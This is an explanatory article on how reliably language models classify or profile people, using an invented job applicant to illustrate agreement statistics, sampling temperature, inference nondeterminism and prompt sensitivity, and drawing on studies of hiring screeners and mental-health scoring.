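# Reliability and consistency of language models used to classify or profile people

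## Profiling people with a language model, and how its consistency is measured

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large collections of text, that produce written answers to written instructions. Employers use them to sort job applications, and researchers use them to estimate personality or the severity of depression from what people write. Both uses are forms of profiling, which means using data about a person to assign a category, score or rank, or to infer an attribute the person did not state. UK data protection law defines profiling similarly, as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including work performance, health, economic situation and reliability, according to *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator.

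Psychologists profiled people with questionnaires long before they had language models. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers estimated psychological traits from text with smaller language models from about 2020, and since 2023 they have moved to general-purpose models such as GPT-4. A general-purpose model can attempt a task from the user's description, without labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot labelling. The survey distinguishes measuring people from having a model play a human participant and from giving the model itself a personality test. Those two activities are not profiling and need different standards of evidence.

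### From a paragraph of text to a decision

Dana, an invented applicant, wants to supervise a warehouse shift. On the application form she has to describe a time when she organised other people's work, and she writes 250 words about a stocktake that went wrong. The employer's software pastes her answer into a prompt, the written instruction that goes to the model. The prompt describes conscientiousness as being organised, responsible and self-disciplined, and instructs the model to score Dana's from 0 to 100, with the number first.

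The model draws each word or part of a word in its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random these draws are. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable option, which removes most of the variation.

The model returns only text, in this case "72" and a sentence about stocktaking, so the employer needs a rule to turn it into a label. The rule takes the first number in the answer and calls 70 or more "high", 40 to 69 "medium" and anything less "low". The software then invites the "high" applicants to an interview and rejects everyone else. Dana gets an interview, but if the model had returned 69, the software would have rejected her even though nothing about her was different.

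The model is only one part of the configuration that produces Dana's rating. A configuration is the full set-up that produces a label, and it consists of the model version, prompt, settings, answer format and the rule for reading the output. A run is one execution of a configuration on one input. Somebody chose every part of the configuration, and a competent colleague might have chosen differently. The reading rule probably gets the least attention. Models sometimes return an answer with no usable number, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, recommends reporting how often that happens. If the software records a missing number as zero, the person is rejected because of a formatting fault. If it drops the case, this lowers coverage, the share of people for whom the system returns a usable label.

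Dana's case contains a numerical score (72) and a category ("high"). An employer with three interview slots might want a ranking instead, with Dana ahead of one applicant and behind another. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a screener as a function that takes two candidates and either picks one or abstains. Abstaining is the right answer when the two are equally qualified, but many real systems have to pick one. Another kind of output is an inferred attribute, as when the model infers from Dana's prose that she is a woman of about fifty, although she mentioned neither her sex nor her age.

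### Constructs, the Big Five and reference labels

Dana's conscientiousness can't be checked against a record, as her age can be against a birth certificate. It is a construct, a property that a theory defines and nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers have to infer it from something observable, such as income, by assuming how the two are related. Using income underestimates the status of an artist who has a fortune but earns little. Jacobs and Wallach give a more consequential example from US health care, where some systems choose patients for extra help by predicting what their care will cost. Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, so even a precise cost prediction would make a sick person who could rarely see a doctor appear healthy.

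For personality, the theory that most concerns profiling is the Big Five, which describes a person by five traits, each a matter of degree. The summary in *External validation of an integrative model of functional impairment*, a clinical paper on dementia, is a convenient one:

- openness: curiosity, imagination, receptiveness to new experience
- conscientiousness: organisation, self-discipline, responsibility
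- extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, positive emotion
- agreeableness: trust, cooperation, concern for others
- neuroticism: a tendency to anxiety and emotional instability

Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires. *Big Five traits and cyberbullying severity as predictors of cyberbystander behavior* quotes some typical items. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements such as "I am someone who worries a lot", and the researcher combines the answers for each trait into a score. Some items are scored in reverse, so agreeing that one "tends to be quiet" lowers the extraversion score.

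An evaluator compares the model's output with a reference label, which is an independent answer. The label can come from self-report, such as a questionnaire score, or from an expert, such as a clinician who interviews someone and judges how depressed they are. It can also be a later outcome, such as how someone performs in a job.

Self-reports, expert judgments and later outcomes all contain error, but of different kinds. Self-reports require candour and self-knowledge; the dementia researchers asked people close to the patients to fill in the questionnaire because the illness reduces insight. Experts disagree and can share a prejudice, which is why Castleman and colleagues object to treating past human hiring decisions as the standard for correct ones. Later outcomes depend on how someone defines them, though they look the most solid. COMPAS, a risk-assessment system used in the US justice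 system, rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten, and its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. In hiring, outcomes are also incomplete because employers can observe job performance only for the people they hired.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same person give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, for a given use. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) treats validity as an argument for one particular interpretation of a score, as do professional testing standards. Nobody can therefore validate a language model "for personality" in general. A score that is good enough to compare the average extraversion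 of two large groups may be far too rough to decide whether one applicant gets an interview.

Lin also discusses a stricter, causal account of validity, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. For a profile drawn from text, Dana's conscientiousness has to affect what she writes, and what she writes has to affect the score in the right way. If a friend wrote her 250 words, the first condition fails regardless of how the model scores them.

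High reliability does not make a measure valid. *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation* quotes the methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, who imagine a yardstick that is 40 inches long instead of 36. It gives the same person the same height every time, but that height is always too low. This is a mild case, since the yardstick still puts people in the right order and anyone who knew about the fault could correct for it. A worse instrument would score extraversion by counting the letters in a job application and reporting the last digit of the total. It would always return the same digit for the same text, but the digit would have nothing to do with extraversion.

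### Why 82% agreement can amount to nothing

The obvious way to check the reliability of a category is to run the system twice and count how often the two labels match. Suppose an employer does this for 100 applicants, labeling each one "high" or "low". Both runs label 81 people "high" and 1 person "low". Of the other 18, nine change from "high" to "low" and nine from "low" to "high".

| | Run 2: high | Run 2: low | Total |
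| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1: high | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Run 1: low | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The runs agree on 82 people out of 100, which sounds respectable. The flip rate, the share of people whose label changes when something that should not matter is changed, is 18%. But each run hands out "high" to 90% of people, and two runs that did so at random would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

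$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance, which comes from how often each run uses each label. Both runs would say "high" by chance for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of people, and both would say "low" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. So $p_e$ is 0.82, exactly the agreement observed, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0$$

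A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is 0 for the table because the first label does not help predict the second. In the second run, 81 of the 90 people first labeled "high" get "high" again, and 9 of the 10 first labeled "low" also get "high", so the rate is 90% for both groups. If "low" means rejection, nine of the ten people rejected in the first run would have passed in the second.

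The calculation depends on the even split of the 18. If all 18 had been "high" in the first run and "low" in the second, chance agreement would be about 0.80 and kappa about 0.08, which is hardly better.

Kappa can fall close to zero despite good raw agreement when the people in the sample are much alike, as Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. Suppose agreement is still 82% but the labels are evenly balanced, so that 41 people are "high" in both runs, 41 are "low" in both, and 18 change label, nine in each direction. Chance agreement is now 0.50 and kappa is 0.64, although the flip rate is unchanged. A low kappa may therefore reflect an erratic system or a sample with very few "low" cases, and a reader needs the full table to see which.

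Kappa also has more than one version. Cohen's calculates chance agreement, $p_e$, from each run's own rate of "high" labels, while another treats chance as a fair coin and sets $p_e$ at 0.50 regardless of the labels. On the first table, Cohen's version gives 0 and the fair-coin version gives 0.64, so anyone who reports "kappa" without naming the version could give either figure for the same 100 applicants.

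Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy, which is to calculate agreement separately for each label. This is the number of people who get the label in both runs, divided by the average number who get it per run. In the first table, agreement is 81/90, or 90%, on "high" and 1/10, or 10%, on "low". The second figure is more useful for judging a system that rejects people.

### Scores: the same order or the same number

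For numerical scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people and not from differences between runs or raters. In its simplest form,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If people's true scores have a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 25, the ICC is 100/125 = 0.80. Now let the employer apply the same system to a shortlist of applicants who resemble one another, with a variance of only 25 between them. The ICC drops to 0.50, although the system is exactly as steady as before. This is the property that makes kappa sink in a uniform sample, and it means that an ICC from the general public does not carry over to a narrower group.

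The simple formula leaves out errors that shift every score by the same amount. Suppose three applicants score 40, 50 and 60 under one wording of the prompt and 50, 60 and 70 under another. Every score has risen by ten, but the order and the gaps are the same. Whether that counts as unreliable depends on how the scores are used. The shift makes no difference to an employer who interviews only the top scorer, but one who interviews everyone above 55 invites one applicant under the first wording and two under the second. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for people who rate photographs: consistency is enough for picking out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement.

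There is an ICC for each purpose. The consistency version ignores shifts that move everybody equally. The absolute-agreement version counts them as error, with an extra term below the line:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{shift}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

For the three applicants, the variance between people is 100, the variance between the two wordings is 50 and the noise is zero. Consistency is therefore a perfect 1.00, and absolute agreement is 100/150, or 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both. If the two are nearly equal, there is little systematic bias. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, it is a sign that everyone scores higher under one condition than another. Many profiling systems end in a cut-off, so a consistency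 ICC alone can overstate their reliability.

### The ceiling that reliability puts on accuracy

Noise also limits how well a score can match anything else. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the relation, which Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives in this form:

$$r_{xy} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{xx} \, r_{yy}}$$

In this setting $r_{xy}$ is the correlation that an evaluator observes between the model's scores and the reference labels, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation there would be without measurement error, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. No correlation exceeds 1, so

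$$r_{xy} \le \sqrt{r_{xx} \, r_{yy}}$$

If the model's scores have a reliability of 0.64 and the questionnaire has one of 0.81, the highest correlation to expect is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An evaluator who observes 0.36 might estimate the underlying correlation as 0.36/0.72, or 0.50. This correction is legitimate, but *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* describes it as unstable, and in noisy data it can produce estimated correlations above 1. An observed correlation in a small sample can also exceed the limit by chance. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful if Dana wrote her text and filled in her questionnaire on the same bad afternoon.

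Low reliability guarantees a low expected correlation with the reference label, but a highly reliable personality score can also correlate weakly with it. The letter-counting instrument has a reliability of 1, so the upper bound on its correlation with the same questionnaire is 0.90, but its actual correlation with extraversion would be about zero. Setting the temperature to 0 raises $r_{xx}$ and therefore the upper bound, but may not change $r_{xy}$.

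### What an evaluator can change

All of these statistics need at least two measurements of the same person, and the result depends on what the evaluator altered between them.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example with Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run | Text, prompt, model version and settings | The employer sends the identical request twice |
| The prompt | The construct and the scale | The prompt lists its criteria in another order |
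| The model | Text and prompt | A different company's model scores her answer |
| The date | The request and the model's name | The employer repeats the request six months later |
| An irrelevant detail | Everything that bears on the job | Her text carries a different first name |

Two of these need care to set up. A new wording tests reliability only if the task stays the same. Kishore treats a prompt that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. Whether a detail is "irrelevant" is also a judgement that depends on the use. A hobby such as sailing is irrelevant to most jobs, but not to a job on a boat. The date belongs in the table because providers update models without notice and without changing the name, which is called version drift. In product drift, the provider replaces or retires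 the model altogether, so the employer has to change models.

The sources of error add up, and Kishore borrows a method from educational testing, generalizability theory, to separate them. If an evaluator averages each person's score over several prompts, models and runs, the error that disturbs the order of people is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person} \times \text{prompt}}}{n_{\text{prompts}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person} \times \text{model}}}{n_{\text{models}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person} \times \text{prompt} \times \text{model}}}{n_{\text{prompts}} \, n_{\text{models}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_{\text{prompts}} \, n_{\text{models}} \, n_{\text{runs}}}$$

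The first term measures how much the wording of the prompt changes the ranking of people, as when Dana scores above a rival under one prompt but below them under another. The second measures the same effect for models, the third measures it for particular pairings of prompt and model, and the last is run-to-run variation plus whatever remains unexplained. Only the last term depends on the number of runs, so an employer who repeats one prompt on one model a thousand times will shrink that term almost to nothing but leave the other three at full size. The repeats will not reveal those three either, because an advantage that Dana gets from the prompt's wording recurs in every run and so looks like a real difference between her and the others.

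## Repeating the same request

An employer who sends Dana's 250 words to the same model twice, with the same prompt and settings, may get a score of 72 the first time and 68 the second. The difference can come from the model, the computers that run it or the hiring software around it.

### Sampling and temperature

Before it draws each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, give the formula:

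$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The software adds the drawn token to the text and starts again for the next one.

The tutorial's example has four possible tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these tokens are the ratings 72, 68, 65 and 80 that a model could give Dana.

| Temperature | 72 | 68 | 65 | 80 | Chance of 70 or more |
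| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% | 87% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 66% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% | 53% |

At temperature 0 the software skips the random draw and returns 72 every time. Dana's result looks perfectly reliable because she passes on every run, even though the raw scores haven't changed and she would have a one-in-three chance of failing at temperature 1. An employer who wants to know how close her case is will learn more from several runs at a higher temperature.

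Dana's prompt tells the model to put the number first, so her rating depends on one draw, or very few. If the model wrote its reasoning first, each token would affect the ones after it, and an early difference in wording could change the number.

Users cannot set the temperature on some recent models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out, and some values produce an error. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that only the default value of 1 is allowed. The documentation for one of the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, marks the temperature as "Cannot be modified".

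### Rounding, and other people's requests

Language models often give different answers to the same request at temperature 0, even though there is no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

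The explanation starts with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Rounding makes the answers vary only if the order of the additions changes. The order can change because a provider processes many customers' requests together, in a batch, and the program splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Dana's rating can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model,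 a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens almost tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small model made on texts processed alone and in batches of 32. The top choice changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of cases where the two highest raw scores were less than 0.05 apart. A bare number like Dana's should therefore nearly always repeat at temperature 0, but a long answer is less likely to. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would differ somewhere about 43% of the time. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, 54% of whole answers differed by at least one token, though a different token need not mean a different result.

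They also found that the effect can disappear at some text lengths. Batching changed nothing in one of their models with texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens it altered the gap between the leading scores in about half the steps for some batch sizes. An employer who tested only texts of one length could wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable for applicants whose texts were longer or shorter.

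Developers can sometimes set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but a seed does not control the batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI offers a seed but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs over time.

### Ten identical applications

A commercial hiring product has more parts that can vary, though an applicant sees only the result. Hydari and Iqbal note that the software may, for example, retrieve different background material, parse the model's output differently, retry after a timeout or consult a database that has changed.

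Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) reports a test of two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, which give applicants a match score for a job. In January and February 2026 the London-based campaign group signed up for free trials as an employer and created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members, one for each role, wrote plain CVs from their real careers, and each sent their CV once to each of the ten listings for their role.

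Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a score of 28%. Differences between the listings cannot fully explain the variation in Talenteria's scores, because they also varied when all ten copies of a CV went to a single listing.

The staff members then had ChatGPT write CVs from the job description and their lists of previous jobs. Talenteria's scores for these varied by at most 0.44 points, but Manatal gave the technologist version both 55% and 78%. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs above the plain ones, although the ChatGPT CVs contained placeholders in place of the degree.

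The effect of the spread depended on the cut-off. In a second round, Privacy International set Talenteria to reject scores below 6, send scores of 6 to 9 to interview and put higher scores in the "offer" pile (*Technical Annex*, 2026). All the technologists scored below 6, so the variation could not have changed their outcome. Two of the ten legal officers scored below 6, so the rule would have rejected them and kept the other eight, even though all ten had the same CV.

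Talenteria did not follow the rule, though. It rejected only two technologists, both with a score of 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. It left three legal officers unsorted, the two who scored below 6 and one who scored 7 and belonged in the interview pile. Since equal scores led to different outcomes, the fault was probably in the sorting software, and replacing the language model that produced the scores would not have fixed it.

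Scores from Talenteria's automated video interviews also varied. The staff members gave the same scripted answers over 16 sessions, but the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The requests were not quite identical, because the interviewing program generated different follow-up questions and sometimes asked a question twice, and nobody speaks a script the same way every time.

Two other findings concern how the products scored applicants rather than whether repeated requests gave the same result. Talenteria, which lets employers set disqualifying questions, gave one star out of four to a technologist who knew C++, Python, JavaScript and other programming languages but not Java or C#. On Manatal, a legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70% after Privacy International added a requirement for any one of six languages, none of which the CV listed as a skill. The group found no explanation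 for the rise, but English was one of the six, so a CV written in English may have met the requirement.

Talenteria (2026) acknowledged "some variability" in its reply, and added that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It said the ChatGPT CVs did better because they matched the wording of the job description more closely, and that employers should not reject anyone on its scores alone. The product ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation during the test. Talenteria has since moved to the GPT-5 family, changed its scoring criteria and let recruiters override a score, and it releases a new version about once a month, so the figures describe an earlier version of the product. Manatal did not reply. The campaigners could see only the outputs, so they could not tell how much of the spread came from random sampling.

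### The same applicant on both sides of the line

If scores follow a bell curve, a range of 1.73 points over ten attempts suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56, or 5.6 on a 100-point scale. Even a smaller spread can make results inconsistent near a cut-off. Suppose Dana's scores average 69 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 3. The cut-off of 70 is a third of a standard deviation above her average, so on a bell curve she passes about 37% of the time.

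If she applied five times, the chance of getting at least one pass and at least one failure would be

$$1 - (0.37^5 + 0.63^5) \approx 0.89$$

An applicant who averages 60, with the same standard deviation, would pass fewer than one run in 2,000. The noise that determines whether Dana passes rarely changes the result for applicants far from the cutoff, so a system can have high overall reliability and still decide borderline cases almost at random.

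### Anxiety and depression scores from speech

Researchers who run the models themselves can separate sources of variation that Privacy International could not. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, used recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about their lives during the Covid lockdown. Each speaker also filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a questionnaire that scores each condition from 0 to 21, on the same day. Three small open models from 2024 estimated both scores from transcripts, with three runs each at a temperature of about 0.7.

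Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4 were very repeatable, with intraclass correlations between runs of 0.95 to 0.96 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.89 to 0.93 for Phi-4. These were consistency correlations, which ignore systematic shifts between runs, but a separate test found no significant shift for either model. Llama-3.1-8B was less repeatable even with human transcripts, with correlations of 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression.

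The researchers then replaced the human transcripts with automatic ones from three versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition program, which got between 8.6% and 10.1% of the words wrong. Gemma and Phi-4 hardly changed. With the least accurate transcripts, Llama's intraclass correlation fell to 0.36 for anxiety and 0.38 for depression. All three runs used the same faulty transcript, but its errors somehow made the model's random draws matter more. A clinic that saw only the final scores might have blamed the model alone.

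Repeatability was a poor guide to which model best matched the questionnaire. With human transcripts, Gemma's rank correlation with the questionnaire was 0.48 for both anxiety and depression. Phi-4 was less repeatable but did about as well on anxiety (0.47) and better on depression (0.56).

Loweimi and colleagues also had the models cite keywords from the transcript as evidence, and checked whether the words were there. At least 93% of the keywords from Gemma and Phi-4 appeared in the transcript, allowing for small spelling differences. For Llama the figure was 77% for anxiety and 81% for depression, because it often supplied clinical phrases such as "lack of motivation" instead of the speaker's words. That phrase appears in the prompt as an example sign of depression, so Llama may have copied it.

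Finding a keyword in the transcript does not prove that it influenced the score. The models' scores correlated with one another at up to 0.87, but of all the keywords that two models cited for a speaker, on average only 7% to 25% appeared on both lists. A clinician who read one model's keywords as the reason for a score would be relying on an explanation that another model, with much the same score, did not give.

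### What averaging can and cannot remove

Loweimi and colleagues recommend averaging three runs to reduce random variation. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of one run and $r_k$ that of the average of $k$ runs. Suppose a single run has a reliability of 0.60, with a variance of 60 between people and 40 from noise. Averaging five runs leaves the differences between people at 60 but divides the noise by five, to 8. The new reliability is 60/68, or 0.88, as the formula also gives:

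$$r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.60}{1 + 4 \times 0.60} = \frac{3.0}{3.4} \approx 0.88$$

Averaging three runs already gives a reliability of 0.82, and averaging ten raises it only to 0.94. The formula assumes that the random errors in different runs are independent. At temperature 0, most runs return the same number, so averaging them gains almost nothing.

Averaging does not settle every borderline case either. The average of five of Dana's runs has a standard deviation of 3/√5, or about 1.3, which still gives her a 23% chance of passing. With 25 runs the chance is about 5%. Her result is now much more predictable, but whether 69 is the right score for her is a separate matter. The average of her runs is

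$$\bar{x} = t + b + \bar{e}$$

where $t$ is the score she ought to get, $b$ is an error that recurs in every run, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of the random errors. More runs bring $\bar{e}$ closer to zero because high and low errors cancel out. They leave $b$ as it was, because an error that always points the same way has nothing to cancel it.

Phi-4 may have made an error of this kind by treating "erm" as a sign of anxiety. It cited "erm" more often than any other keyword as evidence of anxiety, but the speakers' median age was 62, and earlier research on the same recordings had linked such hesitations in older people to arousal, not anxiety. The results from automatic transcripts, which tend to leave out hesitations, are only weak evidence of this error. Phi-4's correlation with the anxiety questionnaire rose from 0.47 to 0.50 with the least accurate automatic transcripts, but it fell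 to 0.43 with the most accurate ones, which also drop words, and differences of this size among 111 people could be chance. The prompt's instruction to look for hesitation markers, with "erm" as the first example, is a simpler clue. Every run used that prompt, so a speaker who often says "erm" could get an inflated anxiety score each time, and averaging the scores would not correct it.

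## Changing the prompt, the answer format or the order of candidates

An employer who repeats one prompt doesn't learn what the model would have returned for a different one. The employer could have worded the instruction differently, asked for a yes or no instead of a score, or listed Dana alongside other applicants. The provider's software may also have added text that the employer never sees, such as the date. Each of these changes the model's input, even though Dana's 250 words stay the same.

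Even a small change can matter if two answers have close scores. In the earlier example of Dana's possible ratings, 72 had a raw score of 2.5 and 68 had 1.35. Suppose a new wording lowers the raw score of 72 to 1.80 and raises that of 68 to 1.85. At temperature 0 the model now returns 68 on every run, so Dana always fails. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) similarly explains that a rewording can change what counts as evidence or how strict the criteria are, which flips labels in cases close to a boundary.

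### Layout and wording

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of prompts (capitals, spacing, punctuation and numbering style) but not the words. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks with several models of the time. The best and worst layouts typically differed by 7.5 percentage points in accuracy, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. With GPT-3.5 the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. A layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so researchers could not find the best layout once and reuse it for every model.

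Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording probably came from how researchers extracted the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on general benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt. Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions when a rigid rule extracted the answers, but stayed close to 90% when a second language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. An employer's rule for extracting scores can cause the same problem. If a new wording makes the model write "Score out of 100: 72", a rule that takes the first number will record 100.

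A model's accuracy can stay steady across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked 300 of the questions for Hua and colleagues and found that the answers from all 12 prompt versions were either all right or all wrong on 73% of them. On the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the version. The questions were not about people, and an answer has more chances to change across twelve prompts than across two, but an employer would want to know if the results for a quarter of applicants depended on which prompt was used.

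Barrie and colleagues turned this kind of check into a routine measurement, the prompt stability score. Their software has a separate program paraphrase the user's prompt, applies every version to the same texts and calculates Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha resembles kappa but works for any number of prompts. For the two runs that agreed on 82 of 100 applicants, alpha is about zero, as kappa was. Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a rule of thumb for good stability, not as a strict cutoff.

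The researchers ran twelve labelling tasks, mostly on GPT-3.5. A few concerned people, including guessing a US senator's party from a tweet and guessing from a short profile whether someone voted for Biden or Trump in 2020. When the researchers removed party and ideology from the voter profiles, the labels became unstable even when the same prompt was repeated. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, did little better on these profiles. Discarding malformed answers did not help, although it largely fixed the instability in a task on survey responses. The shortened profiles probably did not contain enough information to predict a vote, so the prompt's wording could change the label. A paragraph about a stocktake may likewise contain too little information to score Dana's neuroticism.

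### Twenty prompts with one meaning

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) uses the term inter-prompt reliability for the stability of labels across prompts with the same meaning. For each of two tasks, Liu wrote ten formal and ten conversational prompts, keeping the categories and layout fixed, and ran them on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature 0. The first task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. The second was to grade 1,200 statements from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, on its six-step scale of truthfulness. Neither task involved labelling people.

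For any two prompts $i$ and $j$, the pairwise agreement rate is the share of texts that get the same label from both:

$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of texts, $p_i(x)$ is the label that text $x$ gets under prompt $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, and Liu reports the mean and standard deviation of agreement across them. Unlike kappa and alpha, this rate does not correct for chance agreement.

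On the question task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, and worst when asked what kind of answer the person posing the question would expect. On average, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts about 71% of the time, but this agreement varied by more than 40 percentage points between pairs of prompts. Two researchers who word their prompts differently could therefore reach different conclusions from the same texts.

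Higher agreement did not always mean higher accuracy. One of the less accurate prompts agreed with another prompt on 71% of the questions, because agreement includes shared mistakes as well as shared right answers. Two prompts that are each right on 70% of questions could agree on every question, or on only 40% if they never made a mistake on the same one.

Agreement on the PolitiFact task varied by only three percentage points between pairs of prompts, far less than on the question task. The scoring formula probably explains much of this apparent stability, though Liu suggests that factual knowledge keeps the model's answers consistent even when they are wrong. The formula gave partial credit for near misses, and on a six-step scale with even steps, two neighbouring grades count as 80% agreement. When Liu required exact matches, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of statements, and accuracy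 was about 30%. Agreement still varied less between pairs than on the question task, but it was no higher.

Rewording has also changed predictions about people. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), three models predicted drug-related behaviour and harm for 224 profiles under two housing conditions. The researchers paraphrased the prompt and checked whether the predicted difference between the conditions kept the same direction. For overdoses, it did in 100% of profiles with DeepSeek v3.2, 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. For injecting in public, Claude was consistent in every profile and DeepSeek in only 75%. A change from no difference to a tiny one counted as a mismatch, so the lowest figures may exaggerate the problem. Still, an evaluator who tested only one outcome could pick the wrong model for another.

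### Choosing a scale

Even two numerical scales can give different results. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. They used 16 scales, which differed in length, in whether they allowed decimals and in whether they included negative numbers. To compare the scores, they converted each one to a range from 0 to 1:

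$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

where $r$ is the score and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75.

Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range. Some of this is rounding, since a text that scores 0.30 on a fine scale can only score 0, 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale with whole numbers. A detailed scoring guide did not reduce the effect.

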